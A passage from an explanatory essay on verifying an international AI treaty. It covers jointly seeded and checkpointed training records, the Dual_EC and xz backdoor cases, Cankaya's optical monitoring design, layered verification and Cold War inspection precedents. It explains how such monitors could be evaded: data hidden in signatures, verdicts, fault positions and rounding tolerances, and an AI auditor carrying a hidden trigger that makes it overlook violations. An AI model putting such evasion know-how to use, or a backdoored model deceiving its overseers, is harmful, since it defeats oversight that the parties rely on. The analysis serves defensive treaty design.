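The device's workload classifier needs a different method because nobody can review a model's weights like source code. Instead, the parties can keep a record of the training that either side can check. They first agree on the training data and the training program, and record a hash of each. The hashes won't reveal a trigger hidden in the data itself, a problem discussed in a later section.

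Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the examples. Letting one side choose them would be unwise. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can make a model learn behaviour the attacker has chosen by changing only the order of the data.

The two sides can choose the numbers jointly using a hash. Each picks a secret random string and sends the other only its hash. After both hashes arrive, they reveal the strings, and each checks that the other's string matches its hash. They then combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. If the American string is 1011 and the Chinese string is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as one side picked its string at random, however the other side picked its own.

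The hashes stop either side from choosing its string after seeing the other's. Without them, a Chinese delegation that wanted the result 0000 could look at the American 1011 and send the same string back. The strings also have to be long. The other side could hash all 16 possible four-bit strings and find the match, but 256-bit strings have far too many possibilities to try. Whoever reveals second still knows the result first and could claim a technical fault to get another draw, so the parties would have to treat a failure to reveal as a serious matter.

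The combined string then serves as the seed, the starting value from which a program calculates every random number in the training run. Anyone with the seed, the data and the program can repeat the run. The side that does the training saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, at regular intervals and immediately sends the other side its hash. Harack and colleagues describe how to use such hashes. The checker chooses a few items at random, the other side reveals them, and the checker compares them with the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them since. Here, the checker would choose some segments of the training run, repeat each one from the checkpoint before it, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

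Suppose there are 10,000 segments and the checker repeats 300 of them. The checker has a 95% chance of repeating at least one tampered segment if the trainer tampered with 100, but only a 3% chance if the trainer tampered with one. Like sampling chips, this works only against large-scale tampering.

For a monitoring model, though, the two sides may not have to sample, because a workload classifier can be far smaller than the models the treaty limits. If training the classifier takes 10^20 operations, a single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second can repeat the entire run in about three days. Each side could do this at home on its own hardware.

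Sampling is more important when an inspector uses the same technique to check the host's own large training runs, which are too expensive to repeat in full. The host could then prepare data and code that make a false record pass the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists tests for detecting such data and code as an unsolved research problem.

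### Why an honest re-run gives a slightly different result

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

An AI chip keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can slightly change the result. It adds long lists by splitting them among many small processors and combining the partial sums, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips, the software version and even which processor finishes first. The differences grow as each training step builds on the one before, which is a reason to keep the training segments short. They also make the hash of a repeated checkpoint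 useless for comparison, so the checker has to compare the weights themselves and accept any result that is close enough.

A cheat can use this tolerance to make a large change over a whole run, even if the limit for each segment looks strict. Suppose honest rounding moves the weights by a distance of about 1 in each segment and the checker accepts anything up to 3. Over 10,000 segments, honest errors point in random directions and mostly cancel out, leaving a total of about 100 (the square root of 10,000). A trainer who pushed the weights by 3 in the same direction every time could move them by up to 30,000 without failing a single check. Ordinary training would undo some of this, and a checker who repeated many segments might notice that the errors kept pointing the same way.

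If both sides use the same type of chip and the same software, and fix the order of every addition, their results can match bit for bit. They then don't need to allow for any numerical difference and can check the results by comparing hashes. Calculating this way is slower, which would be expensive for a frontier model but hardly matters for a three-day run.

Harack and colleagues mention that a host could also smuggle data out of a monitored building in the last digits of its outputs or timestamps, where everyone expects noise. Re-running the computations exactly would expose data hidden in the outputs, and the device can round off the timestamps to remove data hidden there.

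### Does openness find back-doors?

Building and checking the system together relies on people finding back-doors when they are free to look. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that the FlexHEG design should be fully open-source so that every party can check for itself that it works as claimed. Two well-known cases show how reliable such checking is.

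The first is Dual_EC, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency, NIST, published in 2006 with the NSA's help. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point on the curve by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. The generator keeps a secret number s, and computes its output from s × Q and its next secret number from s × P.

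The generator is insecure if someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q. To see why with ordinary numbers, let Q be 5 and P be 15, so d is 3. If s is 4, the output is 4 × 5 = 20 and the next secret number is 4 × 15 = 60. Anyone who sees the 20 and knows d can calculate 3 × 20 = 60, and can then predict everything the generator will produce. (The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.) Anyone could find d in this example by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve only the person who chose the points could know it, and the NSA had supplied the points without explaining where they came from.

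Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They had only the published standard to work from, so publishing it did let outsiders find the possible back-door quickly. But they couldn't show that anyone knew d, and the standard stayed in force. NIST didn't advise against using it until September 2013, after the *New York Times* reported on leaked NSA documents that pointed to a deliberate back-door. By then companies had built it into their products. One of them, Juniper Networks, announced in 2015 that someone had secretly altered its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q with a different point, apparently taking over the back-door.

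Unlike the public in 2007, a treaty partner could have refused to sign until the NSA explained the points or replaced them. The two sides could also have derived Q from a jointly chosen random string, so that nobody would have known d. Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC as a reason to make designers justify each choice. They also mention DES, an older US encryption standard that the NSA was suspected of weakening, but that example is less clear. The NSA did press for a short key. But around 1990, outside researchers discovered that the cipher's unexplained central tables, which had attracted much of the suspicion, protected it against an attack that the public didn't yet know about. Unexplained choices can lead to false accusations, and a government may refuse to explain them because the explanation is secret.

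The second case is xz, a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began working on it around 2021, made useful contributions, and gradually took over much of the work from its overworked maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a back-door that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines over the internet. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like damaged test data. The instructions that extracted it were in the released package, but not in the public source code that a reviewer would normally read.

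No reviewer caught the back-door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the back-door had reached most of the stable Linux versions that companies run on their servers. Freund could trace the problem because the code was open to him, but he started looking only because the back-door had slowed the logins.

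Reproducible builds would not have been enough here, because two people who built the released package would have got the same infected program and the same hash. The delegations would also need to build only from the source they had reviewed, and to ban any file whose contents they couldn't explain or regenerate. Under these rules, the instructions in Jia Tan's package would never have run.

Defenders of joint development can argue that xz was a worst case. One tired volunteer maintained the program, nobody had paid to have it checked, and he had no reason to suspect his helper. In a treaty project, paid experts would read much less code and would assume from the start that the other delegation might be trying to deceive them. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how often such experts would succeed. Dual_EC and xz are famous because someone found them, and nobody knows how many back-doors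 in open software remain undiscovered.

A delegation that discovers an accidental flaw in the shared design may prefer to keep it secret for its own use. Harack and colleagues propose bringing in outsiders through bug bounties, which are cash prizes for reporting flaws. Each prize would go only to the first person to report a flaw, which gives finders a reason to hurry, and prizes could rise with each new version of the design. A bounty probably won't tempt an intelligence agency, because a working back-door in a rival's monitoring system is worth more to it than any likely prize. But a bounty could lead an independent researcher to report the same flaw, and the agency would then lose its advantage. The design has to be public for this to work, since outsiders can't search for flaws in a design that only the two delegations may see.

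### How far the work has got

Shared code review has worked in at least one demonstration. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect the same code and then run it on private data without revealing that data to each other. He thinks they could apply the method at scale now. However, the partners wanted the exercise to succeed, and nobody was trying to sabotage it.

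Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible way to address every implementation problem they identified. But they expect states to be able to get around the technical methods, both those built into AI chips and those attached from outside, until research progresses substantially. One unsolved task is determining whether an image of a finished chip matches its published design. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to break the proposed devices.

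Both countries would need to trust the results of such research. The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes US and Chinese researchers, on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The paper discusses what it would take to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. It groups the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and describes the three as complementary. According to the abstract, the mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries could accept will take further research, testing and discussion with government and industry.

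## The case for sharing no electronics

Joint construction works only if both countries trust the same chip. Naci Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, thinks rivals should stop aiming for this. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side check the data centre with computers that it alone trusts, and the two sides then compare results. Their computers would exchange information only as light in optical fibres. One name for the design is the Glass Perimeter, because glass forms the boundary between the two sides.

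Cankaya published this early proposal as a working draft so that experts would point out its mistakes, and nobody has built the complete system.

### Controlling what a chip can send

A back-door is useful only if it affects something outside the chip. Hidden circuits can steal a secret only by getting it out of the building, and they can fake a report only by changing a message that somebody reads. Cankaya would therefore have each side assume that the other's machines are full of back-doors and concentrate on monitoring everything those machines send.

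Both sides then need to trust only simple optical parts, such as splitters. In the simplest kind of splitter, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light crosses from one to the other. The splitter contains no circuits or software, and an engineer can examine it under a microscope. Either side could also replace a splitter with a spare at any time and take the original to a laboratory.

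Cankaya argues that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He also thinks there may not be time to develop new ones. His system would use parts that companies already sell, and he wants it to take weeks or months to deploy and to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. It could also avoid some of the arguments over updates to a shared device. The inspector could replace its own hashing machine without asking the host to approve the new chip, because the host judges the machine only by what it sends.

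### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the United States is inspecting a Chinese data centre, and a model there sends an answer to a user. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which all traffic in and out would have to pass. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that China could fill as it liked, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise China could hide messages in the headers or in the gaps between packets. Where a header needs a random number, the two countries choose it jointly.

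A copy of the traffic goes to the inspector's hashing machine, which cuts it into slices, hashes each slice, and sends out only the hashes. The machine doesn't detect where one answer ends and the next begins, because Cankaya wants its circuits to be as simple as possible and impossible to reprogram.

The hashing machine handles the host's secrets, so the host has to check every message it sends. A splitter gives the host a copy of each hash, and the host computes the same hash from its own record of the traffic. But the inspector's machine could hide a signal in the light itself, for instance in its wavelength or pulse timing. The host therefore uses a repeater, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits onward as new light, at times the host controls. The inspector has no reason to trust the host's repeater, so another splitter returns a copy of its output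 to the inspector's machine, which checks that the host changed nothing.

The host has to keep the original traffic for as long as the treaty requires. For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this traffic would come to at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The host also keeps an index showing which hashes belong to which answers.

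Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks the host for the answers behind them. The request travels over a one-way link, which has only a laser at the inspector's end and only a light sensor at the other. The host couldn't have known which answers the inspector would pick, and it can't substitute more innocent ones now because the hashes wouldn't match.

The host then sends the original data, the model's weights and the software settings to a sealed room inside its own data centre. Harack and colleagues would run such checks in a data centre that both sides had verified, but Cankaya would put at least three separate sets of computers in the room: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts, and one from a third party. Splitters send the same data to every set. Each set checks the data against the hash, repeats the model's computation, and determines whether the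 treaty allows this use.

Repeating a large model's work takes fast AI chips, which are too complex to trust. Cankaya proposes that each side control these chips with a small, trusted computer. This computer passes on the user's question but withholds the answer that the host claims the model gave, so a doctored AI chip can't copy that answer and has to do the computation to get the right answer.

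If all the computers agree, a signed verdict leaves the room through splitters and a repeater, like the hashes. By default, the verdict lists only the hashes that passed.

### What a run of clean checks shows

Suppose a share p of the host's traffic breaks the treaty, and the inspector checks n randomly chosen items. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on an innocent item, so the chance that all n checks find nothing is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest share that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

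(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true share were higher than this, the inspector would have found at least one violation more than 95% of the time. With 300 clean checks the limit is 1%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%. The formula doesn't include the size of the data centre, so a larger one doesn't need more checks.

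This works well against a large violation. A run of 10^26 operations would use about 4% of a year's computing on 200,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example. If the host had to account for all of its chips' time, it might try to hide the run by answering users with a small model and claiming that it had used a large one. At least 4% of its answers would then fail when the inspector's computers repeated them, and 300 checks would almost certainly include at least one of these.

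The rule gives much less assurance about a single forbidden output, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. With 10,000 checks a day, the chance that the inspector picks one particular answer is about 1 in 1.7 million. If all of a day's checks found nothing forbidden, that would still be consistent with about 5 million forbidden answers, or 0.03% of 17 billion. Even if a host produced 1,000 forbidden answers every day for a year, the chance that the inspector checked any of them would be only about 19%.

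The rule also assumes that the inspector's computers detect every violation they check. This is reasonable when they only have to establish whether a particular model produced a particular answer, but it is a much bigger assumption when software has to determine what somebody was using the answer for. If the software detects only one violation in ten, the limit rises from 3/n to 30/n, so 10,000 clean checks rule out only shares above 0.3%. If the host finds a disguise that always works, the checks set no limit. Cankaya replies that the records remain available, so the inspector can examine them again years later with better software. That may deter a host, but it wouldn't undo the harm from an answer already used.

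False alarms cause a different problem, because the 3/n rule applies only when every check comes back clean. If the software flagged one in 1,000 innocent answers, 10,000 checks a day would produce about ten false alarms. In the online comments on *A System Overview*, one reader argued that a host could hide its violations among these alarms and wait for the inspector to get used to dismissing them. This is a serious objection to Cankaya's argument that a state that wants to cheat secretly can't risk being caught even once, because that argument works only if the inspector can tell a real violation from a malfunction.

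### Data hidden in hashes and signatures

The design largely removes the host's back-door problem for the hashes. Each slice of traffic has only one correct hash, so the inspector's machine can't hide information in the hash without the host noticing, whatever is inside the machine.

The inspector could still try to guess the data behind a correct hash. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model uses about 200,000 different ones. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash all 200,000 in advance and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing around 100 packets together would make guessing infeasible.

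Signatures are harder to check for hidden data than hashes are, because the host can't recompute them without the inspector's private key. The machine signs its hashes so that the host can't forge them on the way out, but Cankaya's draft doesn't name a signature scheme. If the scheme allows many valid signatures for the same hash, the machine could contain a subliminal channel like the one in the missile silo. The inspector built the machine and may know its key, so the channel could carry the full 200 or so bits per signature.

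At 1,000 signatures a second, the machine could leak about 2 gigabytes a day, or a one-terabyte model in about 15 months. Signing less often would greatly reduce the leak. Cankaya suggests, for a different reason, that the machine could sign a single value that stands for a long list of hashes. One such signature an hour would limit the leak to about 600 bytes a day, which is still enough for a few encryption keys.

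The remedy is again a scheme with only one valid signature per message. RSA with fixed padding qualifies if the host has checked the public key, and so does BLS, a newer scheme based on elliptic curves. RSA-PSS, a common variant of RSA, doesn't qualify because its padding is random, and Ed25519 doesn't because the host can't tell whether the machine followed the fixed rule for deriving its "random" number.

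In the longer term, a large quantum computer could break both RSA and BLS. The United States standardised two replacements in 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, but both give the signer a choice of valid signatures. A treaty meant to last for decades might therefore need either a signature method in which the host supplies part of the randomness or a design without signatures. The inspector could do without signatures if it had its own guarded receiver at the end of a fibre that both sides watched. Cankaya hasn't yet decided where the receiver would be.

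### Data hidden in verdicts

The inspector's computers in the sealed room have access to the model's weights and users' data, so a back-door there would be more dangerous. The verdicts need the same kind of signature as the hashes. With a bad signature scheme, 10,000 signed verdicts a day could leak about 250 kilobytes.

The verdicts themselves can also carry information. If each of 10,000 daily verdicts carried one hidden bit, with "compliant" for 0 and "not compliant" for 1, the leak would be 1,250 bytes a day. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 2 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 37 minutes. A day's leak could also hold a short description of a secret training method. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from this room could matter.

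The host's computers make this much harder because they repeat every check. If the inspector's computers falsely report a violation, the results don't match and no verdict leaves the room. But the inspector can see that a verdict is missing, so Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit. He proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

One bit per fault is an underestimate, because the inspector also learns which check failed. The position of a single fault among 10,000 checks carries about 13 bits. The positions of ten faults carry about 111 bits, enough to leak an encryption key in three days. Cankaya and colleagues use the same reasoning for faults faked by the host. They estimate that a host could hide about 13 bits in each faked hardware failure by choosing where to cut off an answer, or roughly 1,000 bits a day in a large data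 centre.

The parties could reduce the leak by releasing one verdict a day, at a fixed time, for all 10,000 checks together. If the only possible messages were "all passed" and "investigate", each day's verdict would carry at most one bit. The computers could first repeat any failed check inside the room, so that an ordinary glitch didn't hold up the whole day's result. The inspector would learn less about a failure from a single daily verdict, and people would have to enter the room to find out what had happened.

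With this design, the host has to check a few messages, whose possible contents it can count, instead of billions of transistors. That is a real improvement for the host, although a back-door could still do harm. The inspector gains less, because its hashing machine sits in the host's building, where the host may try to tamper with it.

### Training runs and exact repetition

Cankaya's checks suit a model that is already answering users, because each answer is a small piece of work that another computer can repeat. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the monitored boundary might have to surround the whole cluster. An inspector would also have to repeat long stretches of work from a saved checkpoint. Cankaya would start with models in use, and rely on testing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This leaves a large gap for a treaty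 that limits training. The checks can show that chips supposedly answering users weren't secretly training a model, but they can't yet show what happened in a cluster that the host openly uses for training.

Repeated computations also have to give exactly the same answers. If the inspector accepts small rounding differences, the host can hide about 0.1 bits in each token that its models write. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could smuggle out 40 million bits a second this way, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. A host could use this to retrieve the results of secret work.

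One reader of the draft objected that exact repetition would require every program and chip setting in the data centre to always behave identically, which would slow honest work. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that he had tested this. The reader accepted the point for running models but not for training them, where small differences are harder to avoid.

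### Disputes and the third machine

If the host can't produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the check. Other failures are ambiguous. When a repeated answer doesn't match, the host may have lied about what it ran, or somebody may have recorded the wrong software version. When the computers in the room give different results, one of them may be faulty or doctored. Cankaya says the parties must agree in advance on an investigation that attributes the failure to either malice or error, but he doesn't specify how it would work.

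A third country's computers could help settle such disputes, if the host trusted that country with its weights. The parties would have to choose between a majority vote and unanimity. Under a majority vote, the inspector and the third country could together release a verdict that the host's computers had rejected, and could use false verdicts to leak data. Cankaya requires all the computers to agree, which prevents this but lets the host block any verdict against it. The inspector would see that a verdict was missing, however, so a host that often blocked verdicts would look guilty.

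### Keeping the fibres the only way out

All of this works only if data has no other route out of the building. A doctored machine could send data by radio, by sound, or through small changes in the power it draws. Cankaya proposes guards, sensors, jamming equipment and filters on the power lines. For the main data centre, he thinks it is realistic to limit hidden channels to less than about 1,000 bits a second, but not to eliminate them. A host would need about 250 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model at that rate.

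The same rate would be far too high for the sealed room, where an encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second. Cankaya replies that this room might hold only three racks of computers, so the parties could afford to protect it far more heavily than a whole data centre. He still lists how to supply it with power safely as an open question.

The gateway also needs testing. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to copy and record their traffic, but Cankaya and colleagues have tested their version only in a software simulation, which ran at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

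These devices also can't monitor a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Cankaya accepts this and considers finding such sites more a political problem than a technical one.

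## The case for limiting what an undetected back-door could do

A back-door could survive both of these approaches. Joint reviewers can overlook one, and Cankaya's optical design still depends on software to recognise violations. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect certain back-doors in trained models, as a later section explains. A third approach is for the parties to assume that somebody has hidden a back-door that nobody will find, and to design the treaty so that the back-door can do little harm. They would look for violations in several unrelated ways and would not let any single machine decide anything important. Some risk would remain, and the parties would have to agree on how much to accept.

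### How much doubt a government will accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes need to send inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not products of seismology, and that the governments making them also worried about spies among the inspectors. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

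Science could not settle how many inspections would be enough. Suppose 20 tremors a year looked suspicious and one of them was really a nuclear test. Three random inspections would find the test 15% of the time and seven would find it 35% of the time, but the calculation can't establish whether a 35% chance is enough.

People who oppose a treaty for other reasons can exploit such doubts. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and Daley says that opponents of the test ban emphasised the assumptions that made this look easiest. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a 1985 book chapter, gives an example from the 1970s arms talks. According to the chief US negotiator, President Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, although he must have known that they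 would probably refuse. Opponents could exploit the possibility of an undetected back-door even more easily, because nobody can prove that there isn't one.

Daley therefore wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, and to publish how uncertain the results are. An international group of scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the work took two decades, which he thinks is far too slow for AI.

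### Detecting a violation in time to respond

The United States has long judged treaties by a standard that allows for some undetected cheating. In the 1970s, it called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat, according to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might call for a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards were quite similar in practice.

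Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, explained the standard in a December 1987 speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Nitze conceded that the Soviets could hide a missile. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time offered any hope of preventing that, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right. But he argued that the Soviets could not turn hidden missiles into a significant force without testing them, training troops and maintaining bases, all of which the United States could detect.

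By the same reasoning, an AI treaty could tolerate a back-door that hides a few thousand chip-hours when a forbidden training run needs 70 million. Timing is a bigger problem. The run in the earlier example takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. If the monitoring system has a 50% chance of detecting it each week, the inspector has a 75% chance of knowing within two weeks, which leaves another two weeks to act. On a million chips the run takes only three days, and a weekly check would probably come too late. Daley points out that a state has had no warning if it learns of a run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Nitze's argument is also weaker for a finished model, because its owner can easily copy it and use it with far fewer chips than it took to train.

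Detection also has to lead to a response. Woolf reports that many Cold War analysts expected the United States to do nothing even if it caught the Soviets cheating. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that tolerating uncertainty had failed to deter significant Soviet violations, including a new missile and a missile-tracking radar. It was right about the radar, which American satellites found in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty on missile defences.

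### Six ways to detect the same violation

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others. Three of them use devices. The first uses security features in the AI chips, which could keep signed logs of what the chips ran. This layer gives the most detail, but such features have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024 alone. The second uses network taps, which copy the traffic between chips and which the two sides could build jointly. The third uses analog sensors to measure properties such as power and heat. These might show that a job ran more slowly, or used more power, than the declared work required. Engineers could add the sensors to existing machines, but the measurements would have wide margins of error.

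The other three layers rely on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees would see some of what their employer had declared and would meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make them harder to silence. Interviewers would ask staff about a narrow, agreed list of topics and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies would use spies, intercepted messages and hacking, none of which needs the host's permission.

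The layers that rely on people could start much sooner than the devices, and many people could reveal a violation or a back-door. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. An expert with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design, which needs several levels of approval. However, a state could confine the cheating to a small, closely watched team, and AI may reduce the number of people needed.

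Several layers help only if they cover the same violation. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into four checks: that the host has described its declared work truthfully, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A host that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If three layers cover the known data centres and only one covers hidden ones, the host will build a hidden data centre.

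### What a second and third layer add

Suppose three layers each miss a certain violation 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

If the host has hidden a back-door in one layer, that layer misses the violation every time. The chance that all three layers miss it rises to 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the inspector still detects the violation 91% of the time, even without finding the back-door. With only one layer, the back-door would have hidden the violation completely.

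This calculation fails if the layers share a weakness. Suppose that all three use processors from one supplier, and there is a 10% chance that the supplier has added a back-door that disables all of them. To keep each layer's overall miss rate at 30%, let each miss 22% of violations when the supplier is honest. The chance that all three miss is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³ ≈ 0.11.

Three layers with the same supplier would miss 11% of violations, four times the figure for three independent layers. Adding three more layers with that supplier would only reduce the share missed to about 10%, whereas six independent layers would miss fewer than one violation in 1,000.

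Choosing different suppliers is more useful than adding layers. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but this depends on how states build them. The chip features, taps and sensors could all contain parts from one factory or use the same encryption software. Whistleblowing and interviews also share a weakness, since a small, loyal team could defeat both. Combining devices and people is safer, because a flaw that disables a power meter is unlikely to stop an engineer from talking. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping some methods secret, so that a host can't be sure it has defeated them all.

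### Giving the AI less to decide

The monitoring device described earlier uses a trained model to classify the chips' work. The parties could use the model to choose what inspectors examine first, while still randomly checking some of the work it approves. Like Cankaya's random checks, these would work well against a large violation. If a forbidden run took up 10% of a month's computing, a random sample of 50 approved chip-hours would include part of it 99.5% of the time. A back-door in the model would not change that chance, although the inspectors would still need a reliable way to tell what the chips had done.

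A simple fixed rule can perform the critical step of adding up the unexplained chip-hours and comparing the total with the treaty limit. The rule takes a few lines of code, which each side can read and run on its own computers.

Other checks are harder to specify in advance. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of auditor. Fixed software tests require their designers to foresee almost every trick. Human auditors can adapt, but they remember the secrets they see, so the parties might have to isolate them. AI auditors can also adapt, and the parties can erase their memory afterwards, but an AI auditor may contain a hidden trigger. The parties could combine all three. An AI auditor would search for suspicious work, a fixed test would check whatever it found, and officials would decide what to do about a failed test. A back-door in the AI auditor could then make it overlook a violation or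 waste the officials' time, but the auditor could not rule that a party had broken the treaty.

Enforcement needs tighter limits. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement act. For example, chips could reject an order to switch off unless four of five parties had signed it with their private keys. Four parties would then have to conspire to shut down a compliant data centre, but any two could block a justified order. If only three signatures were required, it would take three parties to force a shutdown and three to block one. A host that fears a false shutdown more than a blocked order will want to require four.

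Baker and colleagues also describe chips that would slow down unless they regularly received new licences. The host's own machines would issue the licences, and the inspector would see every request. The inspector could therefore learn about chips that the host had not declared, but could not disable them.

Neither arrangement is safe if the back-door is in the circuit that checks signatures or licences, since that circuit could be built to respond to a secret command. Requiring five approvals also achieves little if all five officials rely on the same false report, so each party needs some evidence of its own. A system that only monitors, with no circuit for switching anything off, avoids the first problem.

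### Falling back on inspection by people

A state that stops trusting a device needs some way to check compliance without leaving the treaty. The parties could agree in advance that either of them may take a suspect device out of use and send inspectors instead.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, compares 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. International bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. Treaties between two states used the states' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. For an AI treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend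 continuous remote monitoring, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Their figures show which kinds of inspection states agreed to, but not which kind caught more violations.

Inspectors are a useful fallback only if they are available when a device fails. New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to a paper by Ifft for the Deep Cuts project. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Rodgers and Horschig, 2026, *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*). An AI treaty would need regular visits even while the devices worked, so that both sides kept trained inspectors and hosts stayed used to admitting them.

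### Slow reviewers, extra targets and disputed alarms

Human review may be too slow if a training run takes three days and officials need a week to discuss an alarm. The treaty could require the host to pause suspicious training for 48 hours while officials investigate. The host would pause the training itself, so the device would need no off-switch, and the inspector could treat a refusal as a warning sign. Training can resume from a saved checkpoint, so the host would lose little more than the two days. Someone could still use a back-door to cause false alarms, but a limit of two pauses a year would cap the loss at about 1% of the year's training time. Pauses would work less well for computers that serve users or the armed forces, because the host may refuse to pause them.

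Review can also become a formality if officials get used to dismissing false alarms, as a reader of Cankaya's draft warned. Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screening, and some insert fake images of weapons into the scans to check that screeners are paying attention. Treaty officials could do the same with invented violations and measure how many reviewers catch.

Another objection is that every extra device gives someone another place to hide a back-door. If each of the three device layers had a 5% chance of containing one that leaks secrets, the chance of at least one leak would be 14% (1 − 0.95³). Adding layers therefore helps the inspector but increases the host's risk. Daley describes how this can become a vicious circle in which a host that fears spying restricts access, the inspector becomes more doubtful and demands more access, and the host's fear grows. Hosts have good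 reason to worry. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed letting American and Soviet aircraft fly freely over each other's territory to reduce fears of a surprise attack, but SIPRI points out that the flights would also have given American bombers the target information they lacked.

Daley proposes letting the host check what the devices collected, what the inspector kept and who saw it, but he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The parties could also rely more on the layers that use people, such as interviews. These add no electronics to the data centre, but an interviewer can also spy.

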